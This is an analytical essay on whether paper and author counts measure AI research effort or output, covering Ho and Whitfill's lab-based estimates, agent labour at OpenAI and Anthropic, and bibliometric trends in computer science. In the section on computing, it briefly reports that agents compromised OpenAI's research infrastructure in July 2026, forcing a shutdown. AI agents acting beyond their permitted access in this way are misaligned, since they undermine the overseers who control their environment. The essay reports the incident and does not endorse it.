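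The difference between an annual count of papers and a benchmark score, which reflects everything researchers have learned so far, doesn't explain the gap either. If the annual number of papers keeps doubling every ten years, the total number ever published eventually doubles every ten years too.

A more promising version may be that each paper improves AI by a certain percentage. Capability could then grow much faster than the number of papers, but its growth rate should double when the number of papers doubles. Douglas and Verstyuk describe growth at roughly constant rates over long periods, with faster growth recently in some measures, so the evidence for this version is weak.

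The simplest conclusion is that AI research has at least two outputs, published knowledge and more capable systems, and that paper counts can't replace a measure of capability. They may still be a reasonable measure of published knowledge.

### Do more papers per researcher mean that ideas are easier to find?

If papers are output and people are input, papers per researcher is a measure of research productivity. This idea came up in an online exchange about a post by Harrison (2024), *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*

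Harrison examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-standing AI journals and conferences, and 1,422 preprints with more than 15 citations. The average number of authors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023. Harrison concluded that the "burden of knowledge" is growing, meaning that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute something new, and so divide the work among larger teams.

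Aaron Scher, a commenter, pointed out that comparing growth in papers with growth in researchers might suggest that ideas are not getting harder to find. If both grew at the same rate, ideas would seem as hard to find as before. Scher had no figures at hand but expected that papers were growing slightly faster, which would make ideas seem easier to find. He did not believe that conclusion, and suggested that publishing norms had changed and that universities now expected graduate students to write more papers.

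The inference has a problem even if every paper contains exactly one idea. Suppose 1,000 researchers publish 1,000 papers a year, and ten years later 2,000 researchers publish 3,000. Each researcher now produces 1.5 ideas a year instead of one, so ideas seem easier to find. But Bloom and colleagues define research productivity by percentage growth. If the field had 10,000 papers at the start and its annual output grew steadily, it has about 28,000 at the end. New papers add about 10% a year to the total at both dates, but this now takes twice as many researchers. By their definition, ideas have become almost twice as hard to find.

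As an alternative explanation, Scher suggested that researchers might meet higher expectations by collaborating more. But collaboration can lengthen everyone's publication list without adding any papers to the field. If ten researchers each write one paper alone, they produce ten papers. If they work in pairs and each person joins two papers, they still produce ten, although every list is twice as long. For the number of papers to grow faster than the number of researchers, researchers must work more, work more efficiently or put less work into each paper.

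Changing norms could raise paper counts without raising output, if students now split between two papers the results that once went into one. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, analysed more than 120 million papers from all of science and concluded that the number of publications is no longer a good metric. They connect this to Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure stops being good once people aim for it. But one of their reasons is that author lists have grown longer, which inflates individual scientists' records more than a field's total.

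In reply, Harrison accepted that cultural explanations were possible and called the evidence from authors and references a weak addition to other evidence. Harrison also noted that the teams of inventors on patents have grown, which academic norms can't explain. This supports the idea that research is getting harder, but it doesn't help the case for papers as output, because if each researcher finds fewer new ideas but publishes more papers, the average paper must contain fewer new ideas.

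## The case that papers measure neither

Papers can measure effort or knowledge only if the research that matters ends up in them, and in AI much of it doesn't. Companies build the most capable systems, and many of the people who train them publish little. A paper count also leaves out the computing behind each experiment and, since 2025, a growing amount of work by AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

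### Research that never becomes a paper

Suppose a researcher writes three papers a year at a university, then joins an AI company and writes none. The annual paper count falls by three and the number of unique authors by one. Yet the researcher may be working just as hard, with far more computing power. The paper count now misses both the researcher's effort and their discoveries.

Much of the work inside such a company would make a poor paper anyway. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use AI, lists the steps that lead to a better model. Researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs during training and fit the ideas that work into the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. A conference paper might describe the improvement and the test results,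 but probably not the months of debugging.

Companies also have a reason to keep their best ideas private, since competitors could use them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside review of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. If companies generally decide what to publish in this way, the more valuable ideas will tend to go unpublished.

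Unpublished research doesn't bias r if it stays a constant share of all research. If that share changes, the growth rate of total research equals the paper count's growth rate minus the published share's growth rate.

For example, suppose that the published share of research falls from 80% to 40% over five years, or by about 14% a year with continuous compounding. If the paper count grows by 30% a year, total research grows by 44%. If software efficiency grows by 60% a year, an analyst who uses papers as the input would calculate an r of 2.0, while the correct value is about 1.4. An analyst who uses papers as the output would underestimate output growth and therefore r.

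### Ideas that cross between fields

The idea production function assumes that the research on its right-hand side produced the progress on its left. Residual connections don't fit this assumption, because language model researchers adopted them largely from computer vision. Treating papers as output doesn't solve the problem, because the original work then counts as vision output even though it also improved language models a great deal.

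Adding the other field's papers helps only if we know how much they matter. Suppose that, with continuous compounding, language research grows by 50% a year, vision research by 20%, and the software efficiency of language models by 110%, which means that it triples every year. The table shows three ways to define the input.

| Research included | Growth of input | r |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | 50% | 2.2 |
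| Both fields, with vision responsible for 30% of the useful research | 41% | 2.7 |
| Every paper in both fields, if vision has four times as many | 26% | 4.2 |

The second row weights each field's growth by the field's importance to language models, and the third row weights it by the field's number of papers. Most vision papers have little to do with language, so the third row gives vision too much weight. But OpenAlex labels papers by topic, not by how much they helped another field, so the 30% in the second row would have to be a guess.

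### The computing behind an experiment

One paper may report an afternoon's work on a single chip, and another may report weeks of training on thousands of chips. Each counts as one paper, and counting authors instead would not measure the difference either.

Computing and headcount can diverge widely, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On July 20, the company temporarily shut down a system it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to new restrictions. The researchers were still employed and working, so a headcount would not have shown a drop in research input. Neither would a paper count, at least until much later.

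In more normal times, computing power has let each person do more. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Coding agents may be part of the reason, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, and the data don't separate the two effects.

### Research done by AI agents

AI did little research itself for most of the period that existing estimates of r cover. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, which they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024.

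The assumption no longer holds. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than its people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. If that count is taken at face value, the organisation had 4.1 times as much labour as its headcount implied.

An hour of an agent's time is usually worth much less than an hour of a researcher's. People still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

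Even so, the effect on growth rates can be large. If an agent's workday is worth a tenth of a person's, agents added at most 10% to OpenAI's research labour at the start of June but 31% by mid-August. Labour per employee therefore rose by at least 19% in two and a half months. At that pace it would more than double in a year, even with no new employees or papers.

More recent figures suggest that the growth continued. In August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. By October, this had risen to $2,400, according to OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November. That is about two doublings in two months, which agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Spending does not measure effort either, because researchers may give agents work they would not have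 thought worth doing themselves.

Agent hours also can't be converted into human hours at a fixed rate. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of the time at writing complex code for running finished models. An agent hour may be worth a lot in one kind of work and almost nothing in another, and its value can change within months.

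Anthropic measures the share of R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, instead of hours. According to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If people did as much work as before, and the shares reflect equal amounts of effort, total research labour grew by about a third in five months, on top of any growth in staff.

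Progress at Anthropic has also sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The wide range shows that even outsiders with access to a laboratory's internal evidence can't measure research output precisely.

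It is also hard to tell input from output in the companies' own reports. OpenAI lists research experiments among its outputs, along with lines of code and an index of model capability. But in the idea production function, experiments count as input, because they use researchers' time and computing in the hope of finding something.

### Ho and Whitfill's measure from OpenAI's staff and computing

Ho and Whitfill's alternative to paper counts, based on OpenAI's staff and computing, needs three growth rates and one weight. The rates in the table are continuously compounded, so a rate of 1.1 means multiplying by e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

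| Quantity | Growth rate per year | Increase in one year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing | 1.3 | 3.7-fold |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3-fold |
| Software efficiency of language models | 1.1 | 3.0-fold |

The weight is the elasticity of research input with respect to computing, which is the percentage by which research input rises when computing rises by 1%. Ho and Whitfill use 0.67, which leaves 0.33 for labour. The growth of input is then the weighted average of the first two rates:

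0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

Dividing the growth of software efficiency by this figure gives

r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96

By this measure, OpenAI's research input grew slightly faster than software efficiency, so returns are just below the threshold of 1. Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimate for language models was about twice as high. Both estimates use roughly the same growth rate for software, so nearly all of the difference must come from how fast the input grew.

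Ho and Whitfill estimate the elasticity from OpenAI's budget. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on computing for research, which makes computing 59% of the total. The figure rises to about 75% if they count only research staff, include the shares that employees receive and use a broader definition of R&D. They use the average of the two figures. Like Douglas and Verstyuk, they assume a competitive market, but the market for AI research may not be competitive.

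With Douglas and Verstyuk's elasticity of 0.2 instead of 0.67, OpenAI's input would have grown at 0.94 and r would be 1.17. The higher elasticity clearly fits OpenAI better, but the average for all AI research, including universities with few chips, presumably lies between the two.

An r of 0.96 is too close to 1 for us to conclude much from it. If software efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, r would be slightly above 1. An error in the computing figure could also make r lower. Ho and Whitfill took the growth rate from OpenAI's annual spending on computing, and a dollar buys more computing each year. If they didn't adjust for this and prices fell at a rate of 0.3 a year, the quantity of computing grew at a rate of 1.6 a year, and r would be about 0.81.

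### What happens if computing stays fixed

The calculation above covers a period when staff and computing both grew. Ho and Whitfill make a separate adjustment for a future in which AI systems replace human researchers but the supply of computing for experiments doesn't change.

They use the Cobb-Douglas form, a standard equation in economics in which the two inputs are multiplied together:

research input = computing^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

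Suppose software efficiency doubles, and with it the number of automated researchers. If computing also doubled, research input would double. With fixed computing, it rises only by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 26%. When labour grows in proportion to A and computing stays constant, the idea production function becomes

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ/3 − β)

Progress now speeds up only if λ/3 is greater than β, which means r must exceed 3, or equivalently, r/3 must exceed 1. Dividing by three lowers the laboratory estimate from 0.96 to 0.32 and the central estimates from papers from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Even the top of the highest 90% interval, 3.21, becomes only 1.07.

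With the same r of 1.5, progress could accelerate if computing grew along with the number of automated researchers, or slow if it didn't, so the adjustment doesn't correct an error in r. The adjustment also depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, in which enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computing, though with computing fixed, doubling research input takes eight times as much labour.

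### Whitfill and Wu's data on four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tested how easily labour can replace computing, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They used no paper counts. They took headcounts from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and computing prices from the cost of renting AI chips.

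The wages of AI researchers have risen relative to the price of computing. If companies responded by using much more computing per worker, they can probably substitute one for the other easily. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A σ of 2 means that when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing, companies use about 2% more computing per worker.

In Whitfill and Wu's first model, σ is 2.58, so labour can replace computing fairly easily. Their second model assumes that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the training runs for the best current systems, so each experiment needs more computing as those systems grow. This model gives a σ of about zero, meaning that more researchers are useless without more experiments.

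The two results have opposite implications for fully automated research with a fixed supply of computing:

| Substitution between labour and computing | Condition for accelerating progress |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ equal to 1), with Ho and Whitfill's elasticity | r above 3 |
| Difficult (σ below 1) | β below zero |

A β below zero would mean discoveries get easier as the technology improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because even a constant number of human researchers could then produce explosive progress.

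The second model has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu's only figure for research computing came from OpenAI in 2024, when the company reportedly spent a third as much on it as on training. They applied this ratio to every company and year. Because the second model defines the number of large experiments as research computing divided by training computing, this assumption makes the number the same every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed. The first model uses better data but leaves out the possibility that experiments have to grow.

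Whitfill and Wu's data also do not give a value for r, so they refer to Erdil and colleagues, whose estimates for AI are based on author counts. Laboratory data have therefore not yet replaced publication data, even in work that set out to measure labour and computing directly.

### What laboratory measures leave out

Defenders of paper counts can point to the academic research that OpenAI's figures leave out. Ho and Whitfill suspect that both staff and computing have grown more slowly at universities than at companies. If so, total research input grew more slowly than OpenAI's, and r should be higher than 0.96.

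Even very little academic influence would change the conclusion. Suppose academic research input grew at a rate of 0.3 a year. If academic research accounted for 6% of the research behind better language models, r would rise to 1, and if it accounted for 30%, r would rise to 1.23. Ho and Whitfill mention the counterargument that ideas from outside the large companies may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they will work in very large models. That is a good reason to give academic research a small weight, but 6% is already a small weight.

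Laboratory figures also depend on the kind of assumption that critics object to in paper counts. PitchBook's headcounts combine researchers with sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu argue that this doesn't matter as long as the proportions stay the same. A defender of paper counts could likewise argue that unpublished research doesn't matter as long as its share of all research stays the same.

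A poor proxy can still give a good estimate of r if its error grows at a known rate. For the 2010s, an analyst might compare the staff lists of AI companies with the names on papers to estimate how the published share of research changed, and then correct the growth rate of paper counts. The estimate would be rough, but publishing habits probably changed slowly enough for a correction to remain useful for several years.

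Work by AI agents is much harder to correct for, because it has grown so quickly. A correction based on Anthropic's 1% share in March 2026 would have been useless by August. The companies have begun to publish some of the necessary data, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much R&D AI performs and how companies allocate their computing. But the published figures cover a few companies over a short period. They would also have to be combined with a measure of the academic research those companies use, and papers may still be the best source for that.

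## Are researchers publishing more papers each?

Whether researchers now publish more papers each depends on how one credits a paper with several authors. People often complain that they do, and that paper counts therefore overstate the growth of effort.

The relation between paper counts and author counts can be written as

papers = unique authors × papers signed per author ÷ authors per paper

The first two multiplied together give the number of signatures, one for each author's name on each paper.

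Suppose 100 authors sign two papers each, working in teams of two. They produce 200 signatures and 100 papers. Some years later, 200 authors sign four papers each in teams of five, producing 800 signatures and 160 papers. The average author's publication list has doubled, but the field now publishes 0.8 papers per author, down from 1.0, because team size has grown faster than publication lists.

Papers signed per author is the average under full counting, and papers per head is the average under fractional counting. Researchers in this field could be publishing twice as much as before by the first measure and a fifth less by the second. Only papers per head shows whether the number of papers is growing faster or slower than the number of authors.

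### Computer science since 2010

The most detailed measurements come from Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*. They counted computer science papers from 2010 to 2025 in three places: preprints on arXiv, journal and conference papers in the DBLP catalogue, and submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They also looked separately at eight AI-related arXiv categories, such as machine learning, computer vision and robotics, which accounted for 70% of the growth in computer science preprints.

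The table shows how the averages changed. The arXiv rows compare 2010–2012 with 2023–2025.

| Papers included | Papers signed per author (full counting) | Authors per paper | Papers per head (fractional counting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI categories on arXiv | +69.5% | +87.2% | −9.5% |
| All computer science on arXiv | +53.1% | +80.0% | −14.9% |
| ICLR submissions, 2017–2025 | +37.3% | +43.7% | −4.5% |
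| DBLP, 2010–2023 | +9.9% | +34.8% | −18.5% |
| Mathematics on arXiv | +3.7% | +25.4% | −17.3% |
| Physics on arXiv | +17.7% | +55.4% | −24.3% |

In all six cases, the average author signed more papers a year, but papers per head (total papers divided by the number of distinct authors) fell. For computer science on arXiv, the average author signed 1.54 papers a year in the early period and 2.36 in the late one. The average team grew from 2.64 authors to 4.75, so papers per head fell from 0.58 to 0.50.

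Li and colleagues then split the growth in papers into the growth in authors and the change in papers per author. With continuous compounding, these two rates add up to the growth rate of papers. In the AI categories, papers grew by about 28.8% a year, authors by 29.5%, and papers per author by −0.8%. The growth in authors therefore accounts for 102.7% of the growth in papers. A share above 100% means the field gained authors faster than papers. The share is 101% for ICLR submissions, 106% for all computer science on arXiv and 134% for DBLP.

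As a check, Li and colleagues repeated the calculation, crediting each paper only to its first author, who in computer science is often the person who did most of the work. Growth in the number of first authors still explains 97% of the growth in AI papers. The share is a little lower for computer science between 2022 and 2025, at 91%, so first authors seem to have led slightly more papers each since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

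Between 2010 and 2023, the annual number of computer science papers grew 12.3-fold on arXiv but only 2.0-fold in DBLP, partly because researchers who already published in journals and conferences started posting preprints too. These preprints add both papers and authors to arXiv, so they have little effect on the number of papers per author. But using either count from arXiv alone would greatly overstate the growth of research effort in computer science.

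### Earlier decades and other sciences

The number of papers per author was already falling before the deep learning boom. Blackburn, McKinley and Xie (2019), in *Author Growth Outstrips Publication Growth in Computer Science*, studied conference and workshop papers from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Between 1990 and 2012, the annual number of papers grew 5.5-fold and the number of authors 7.3-fold. The average author was named on slightly more papers a year, 1.4 instead of 1.2 (full counting). When credit for each paper is divided among its authors (fractional counting), the average fell from 0.54 papers a year to 0.41, because teams grew from 2.1 authors to 3.4.

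*Researchers’ Individual Publication Rate Has Not Increased in a Century* (Fanelli and Larivière, 2016) provides the longest record for science in general. Fanelli and Larivière followed 41,427 researchers who began publishing between 1900 and 1998, and counted the papers each published in the first 15 years of their career. To avoid merging people who share a name, they used only authors with at least three initials. Researchers in most disciplines published more papers after 1980, but the number of co-authors grew faster. When they divided each researcher's papers by the average number of co-authors, output was flat or falling in most disciplines. The number of first-author papers per researcher didn't increase overall either.

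The study's sample leaves out anyone who stopped publishing within 15 years, whereas an annual count of unique authors includes people who publish only once. An influx of one-time authors therefore can't explain the finding that people with long careers produced no more papers per head than earlier generations. However, the study has no separate category for computer science, and its data end in 2013.

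More recent figures from biology are consistent with this. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* covers young researchers at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. In each of three successive cohorts, researchers averaged 3.6 papers by full counting, while the number of authors per paper more than doubled between 1995 and 2020. The two later cohorts published fewer first-author papers than the earliest one.

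Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, found a similar pattern in 17 million journal articles from 23 fields. Papers signed per author rose until 2020, but fractional output fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. It seems to have fallen faster since then, although this may only reflect delays in adding new articles to the database.

They suggest gift authorship, the practice of listing people who contributed little or nothing, as a possible cause. If a team adds a colleague who already publishes that year, the colleague's publication list gets longer and the team gets bigger, but the field still has the same number of papers and authors. Papers per head falls only if the gift goes to someone who would otherwise have published nothing. Gift authorship among established researchers can therefore explain the longer publication lists, but not the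 decline in papers per head.

### Why some figures point the other way

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that large AI conferences have become unsustainable. They report that what they call the publication rate per author is over 4.5 papers a year, more than double the rate a decade earlier. Their formula divides the number of papers at leading AI conferences by the number of "effective faculties". These are professors in the CSRankings database, and someone who works in several areas counts as a fraction of a person in each. Doctoral students and company researchers write many of the papers but aren't counted in the denominator, so the figure isn't the number of papers per author.

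The figure measures papers per professor, which rises when professors supervise more students. Suppose a professor supervises three students who each write one paper a year. If the group grows to six students, papers per professor double from three to six, but papers per person, counting the professor, rise only from 0.75 to 0.86.

Research groups probably grew. Blackburn and colleagues report that 104 North American computing departments produced 7.0% more PhDs each year between 2003 and 2014, while their faculty grew by 1.4% a year. These data mostly predate the decade that Chen and colleagues studied, but more students per professor would explain how papers per professor could double while papers per person fell.

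Stories about extremely productive researchers also make it seem that everyone publishes more. In *Publication Trends in Artificial Intelligence Conferences*, Azad and Banu (2024) used full counting to examine 87,137 papers from 11 conferences between 2014 and 2023. One person's name was on more than 80 of the papers published in 2023. At that year's CVPR, a computer vision conference, about 1% of authors had five or more papers each, and more than half of the papers had at least one of them as an author.

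Their share would be much smaller by fractional counting. If each of those papers had five authors and only one was in the top 1%, the top 1% would receive a fifth of the credit for half the papers, or 10% of the total. Data from Li and colleagues give a similar figure for all of computer science on arXiv. In 2025, about 0.8% of authors had more than four papers each by fractional counting, and they accounted for about 11% of the papers.

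Prolific authors probably inflate the paper count less than people often assume. A professor who signs 80 papers has presumably written few of them, and most would exist without the professor's name. The name adds 80 signatures to the field, which raises the average number of papers per author under full counting but doesn't change the number of papers.

Some institutions have tried to discourage such long lists. IJCAI, a general AI conference, limits each author to eight submissions a year, and authors with five or more accepted papers appear on less than 3% of its papers. That tells us little about how much its authors publish elsewhere. The data company Clarivate left 432 people off its list of highly cited researchers in November 2025 because of their extreme publication levels, as Grove (2026) reports in *Do we really need to worry about hyper-prolific authors?*

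### A widening gap between authors

An average can stay stable despite large changes among individuals. Li and colleagues compared the people who published computer science papers on arXiv in 2021 with those who did in 2025. Fewer than half of the 2021 authors also published there in 2025. The table describes the 2025 authors, using fractional counting. Its two columns of shares are calculated from Li and colleagues' figures.

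| Authors in 2025 | Number | Papers per head | Share of authors | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First arXiv computer science paper after 2021 | 203,928 | 0.33 | 66% | 44% |
| Returned after publishing none in 2021 | 36,574 | 0.49 | 12% | 12% |
| Also published in 2021 | 68,081 | 0.99 | 22% | 44% |

The people in the last row had averaged 0.70 papers each in 2021, so their output rose by 41%. But the average for the whole field fell by 1%, because so many of the other authors had only a small share in one paper.

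This 41% increase does not contradict Fanelli and Larivière, who compared different generations at the same stage of their careers. Li and colleagues followed the same people for four years. A doctoral student in 2021 could be leading a research group by 2025, and would probably have published more in any era.

Getting older doesn't explain everything, though. Inequality in output across all authors rose more between 2021 and 2025 than in any other four-year period since 2010. Li and colleagues also divided authors into twenty groups with similar records, based on how much they had published in 2018–2020. Among those who published in both 2021 and 2025, inequality rose within every group.

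The top 5% of researchers, ranked by first-author papers, raised their average by about a third. Their median stayed at two papers a year, so a minority of them accounted for most of the gain. Li and colleagues mention unequal access to AI tools as one possible cause, but they have no data on who used the tools.

### Who the new authors are

With two-thirds of authors new since 2021, the equal weight that a unique-author count gives to occasional and full-time authors matters a great deal.

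Suppose a field has 100 full-time researchers and 100 occasional authors who each give it a tenth of their time, which makes 110 person-years of work. Later it has 200 full-time researchers and 600 occasional authors, or 260 person-years. The number of authors has quadrupled, but the amount of work has grown only 2.4-fold. If a paper takes as much work as before, the number of papers also grows 2.4-fold.

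Roughly three-quarters of the people who posted their first computer science paper on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Over that period, the number of newcomers who came from computer science grew 6.9-fold, the number whose earlier papers were all in other fields grew 19.9-fold, and the number with no earlier papers on record grew 20.9-fold.

In 2024, about 26,000 newcomers had previously published only outside computer science, 40% of them mainly in medicine and the life sciences and 35% in engineering. Some will have switched fields. Others, such as doctors who label scans for a machine learning project, presumably spend most of their time on other work.

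Many authors also leave quickly. Li and colleagues followed people whose first computer science paper appeared between 2010 and 2022. Most had a co-author already established in the field, but 29% of this group still published nothing more in computer science over the next three years, and only 41% published in the third year. When everyone on the first paper was a newcomer, 48% published nothing more over the same period.

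A growing share of authors receive credit for less than a quarter of a paper. The share rose from 47% in 2021 to 57% in 2025 among authors in their first year on arXiv, and from 20% to 27% among those who had been there for at least four years. In 2025, nine in ten of these low-output authors had only one paper, which had at least five authors.

A small share of a paper can represent a lot of work, since a doctoral student may spend a whole year on one as the second of six authors. Some of the earlier growth in author numbers also came from people who kept publishing for years. Blackburn and colleagues found that the number of authors in at least their fifth year of publishing grew 12-fold between 1990 and 2012, faster than the total number of authors.

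Counting only these established authors to remove the occasional ones would exclude everyone who arrived after 2021 from the 2025 count. These newcomers are two-thirds of that year's computer science authors on arXiv, and many are probably students who do much of the day-to-day research.

Unique-author counts also depend on how often people publish. If 1,000 researchers each publish one solo paper every two years, about 500 of them appear in an annual count. If they all start publishing every year, the count doubles to 1,000, although the field has no more researchers. Analysts sometimes count authors instead of papers to avoid the effect of changing publication habits, but this only works for people who already publish at least once a year.

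### Which count is closest to labour?

Combining the figures from Li and colleagues gives three possible growth rates for AI research on arXiv between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025, all with continuous compounding:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Papers | 28.8% |
| Unique authors | 29.5% |
| Signatures | 33.6% |

The total number of authorships is a poor measure of research effort because it rises whenever teams get larger, even if the same people write the same papers. Adding up the publication lists of everyone in a field has the same problem, since it counts each paper once for every author.

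The choice between papers and unique authors matters much less, because the two differ by only about 10% after 13 years. The number of authors is accurate if the average author's research time in the field stayed the same, and the number of papers is accurate if that time fell by about 10%. Papers are the better measure if it fell by more than about 5%. A fall that large is plausible, because growing numbers of authors come from other fields or have a small part in one paper, but nobody has measured it directly.

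On this evidence, the paper count is probably a slightly better proxy for labour in machine learning up to 2025 than the number of authors. Extra names on a paper also don't change it. This assumes that a typical paper still takes the same amount of work. If teams grew because each project now takes more work, the number of authors would be the better proxy.

The figures also weaken two earlier suggestions. In AI, the number of papers has grown slightly more slowly than the number of authors, whereas Scher expected papers to be growing slightly faster than researchers. The other suggestion was that Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r were lower than those of Erdil and colleagues because Ho and Whitfill counted papers instead of authors. Counting papers should have made their estimates slightly higher, unless the narrower fields they studied behaved differently from AI as a whole. A change in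 the data or in the choice of years now seems a better explanation.

### Mathematics in 2026

AI tools may be about to reverse the decline in papers per head by letting one person do work that used to need a team. *Return of the solo author* (Matsui, 2026) analysed 126 million peer-reviewed papers and found that the long decline in single-author papers stopped or partly reversed after late 2022. The change appeared in 23 of 26 fields, including computer science. People who had previously published only with others also began to publish alone, so new people entering research do not fully explain the change.

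The effect is clearest in mathematics. Contaldi (2026) compared mathematics papers submitted to arXiv in September 2025 and September 2026, leaving out any also listed under computer science. The number of papers rose from 3,945 to 8,203. The average author signed 1.27 papers in the month, up from 1.11, while the average team shrank from 2.33 people to 2.09. Dividing papers signed per author by team size gives papers per head, which rose 27%, from 0.48 to 0.61.

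Contaldi found no such break in submissions to the AI categories, where the number of papers was already growing very quickly. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month, but submissions did not visibly fall in the first three weeks.

Contaldi calculates that 67% of the growth in mathematics came from more authors, 18% from more papers per author and 15% from smaller teams. The 67% probably overstates the contribution of new people, because it is based on single months. A mathematician who goes from submitting two papers a year to six is three times as likely to appear in any given September. The number of authors rose by 64% between the two Septembers, and it is hard to believe that the number of working mathematicians grew nearly that much.

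## Does a paper still contain as much research as it did?

Papers per head in AI barely changed up to 2025, but the papers themselves may have changed. If a typical paper now takes less work or adds less knowledge than it did in 2010, the count exaggerates growth. What an extra paper adds depends on where it came from:

| Kind of extra paper | Adds human effort? | Adds ideas? |
|---|---|---|
| A new finding from a new project | Yes | Yes |
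| A duplicate of another group's work | Yes | No |
| A failed attempt | Yes | A few, since others learn what not to try |
| One slice of a study that could have been a single paper | Only some writing | No |
| A mostly machine-written paper with a real result | Little | Yes |
| A mostly machine-written paper without one | Little | No |

A paper count gives all six the same weight, so what matters is whether some kinds have become more common.

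### Salami slicing

Salami slicing means dividing one study into several papers, each with little content. A team that tests a new training method on images, text and speech could report the results in one paper or three. Three papers take more writing but hardly any more research, and readers learn nothing extra.

The incentive to slice research into more papers comes from employers and funders. The organisers of ICLR explain in their 2027 submission policies that institutions use publications to help allocate jobs, tenure and grants, and that competition for jobs pushes even established researchers to publish more. Slicing lets researchers lengthen their publication lists without starting a new project that might fail.

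Nobody seems to have measured salami slicing directly in machine learning. The nearest figures come from medicine, and they vary widely. *On the prevalence and scientific impact of duplicate publications* (2009) reviews several of them. About 1.35% of the entries in Medline, a medical database, duplicated another entry by the same authors. A study of plastic surgery found some redundancy in less than 1% of papers, while in a small sample from nursing, duplicates and slices together made up as much as 28%. The differences probably come as much from definitions as from the fields, because someone has to judge whether two papers belong together.

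The evidence for computer science is only suggestive. *Patterns of Text Reuse in a Scientific Corpus* (2014), a study of arXiv, notes that physicists accept recycled material in conference papers, which carry little prestige in physics. In computer science, where conferences are a primary place to publish, heavy self-copying was not the norm. This doesn't rule out splitting one study into several papers, since those papers needn't share any text.

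If AI researchers had become much more likely to split a study into several papers, papers per head should have risen, unless each study also took more work. Even a large increase in splitting would have a modest effect in a field that grows this fast. If 10% of studies became two papers at the start of a decade and 30% did at the end, papers per study would rise from 1.1 to 1.3, adding about 1.7 percentage points a year to the growth of the paper count. AI papers on arXiv grew by 28.8% a year, but in a field growing by 3% a year, the same change would account for more than half of the growth.

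### Duplicates, failures and resubmissions

Machine learning has so many researchers that different groups often work on the same thing without knowing it. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, give the example of GoogLeNet and VGG, two image recognition networks that separate groups developed in parallel. Both papers belong in a measure of effort because both groups did the work, but counting both as a measure of ideas would count whatever they have in common twice.

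Researchers rarely publish failed attempts, so other groups may repeat them. Karl and colleagues want conferences to accept more papers about failures. If they did, the paper count would get closer to total effort, but it would also jump without any increase in effort that year.

Some successful papers add very little. Karl and colleagues cite a review of 2,212 studies that used machine learning to detect COVID-19 or predict its course. The reviewers examined the 62 most promising in detail and found that none of the models was clinically useful.

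Submission counts have the further problem that they include some work more than once, because authors often send a rejected paper somewhere else. *How near-duplicate detection improves editors' and authors' publishing experience* (2021) found that 25% of manuscripts at the publisher Elsevier had a near-duplicate submitted earlier, and that over 90% of those pairs were resubmissions. The rate may differ for machine learning conferences, but their submission counts also include repeats.

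There is some evidence that papers have become more repetitive. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, took 300 papers per year from each of eight fields and compared each year's papers with 3,000 from the preceding five years. They looked for passages with nearly the same meaning but no run of five identical words. In machine learning, the share of text with such a match was about three times as high in 2025 as in 2015–2020. They left out pairs of papers with a shared author, so they could not detect salami slicing.

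Even after the tripling, matched passages made up only 1.3% of the text in 2025, averaged over the eight fields, and stock phrasing could explain many of them. Doron-Arad and Mossel also used a language model to find pairs of passages that made essentially the same scientific point. It found 139 pairs in 2025, compared with about 26 a year in 2015–2020. These pairs are better evidence of repeated ideas, but a paper can repeat a familiar point in one passage and still reach a new result.

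### Papers that take more work

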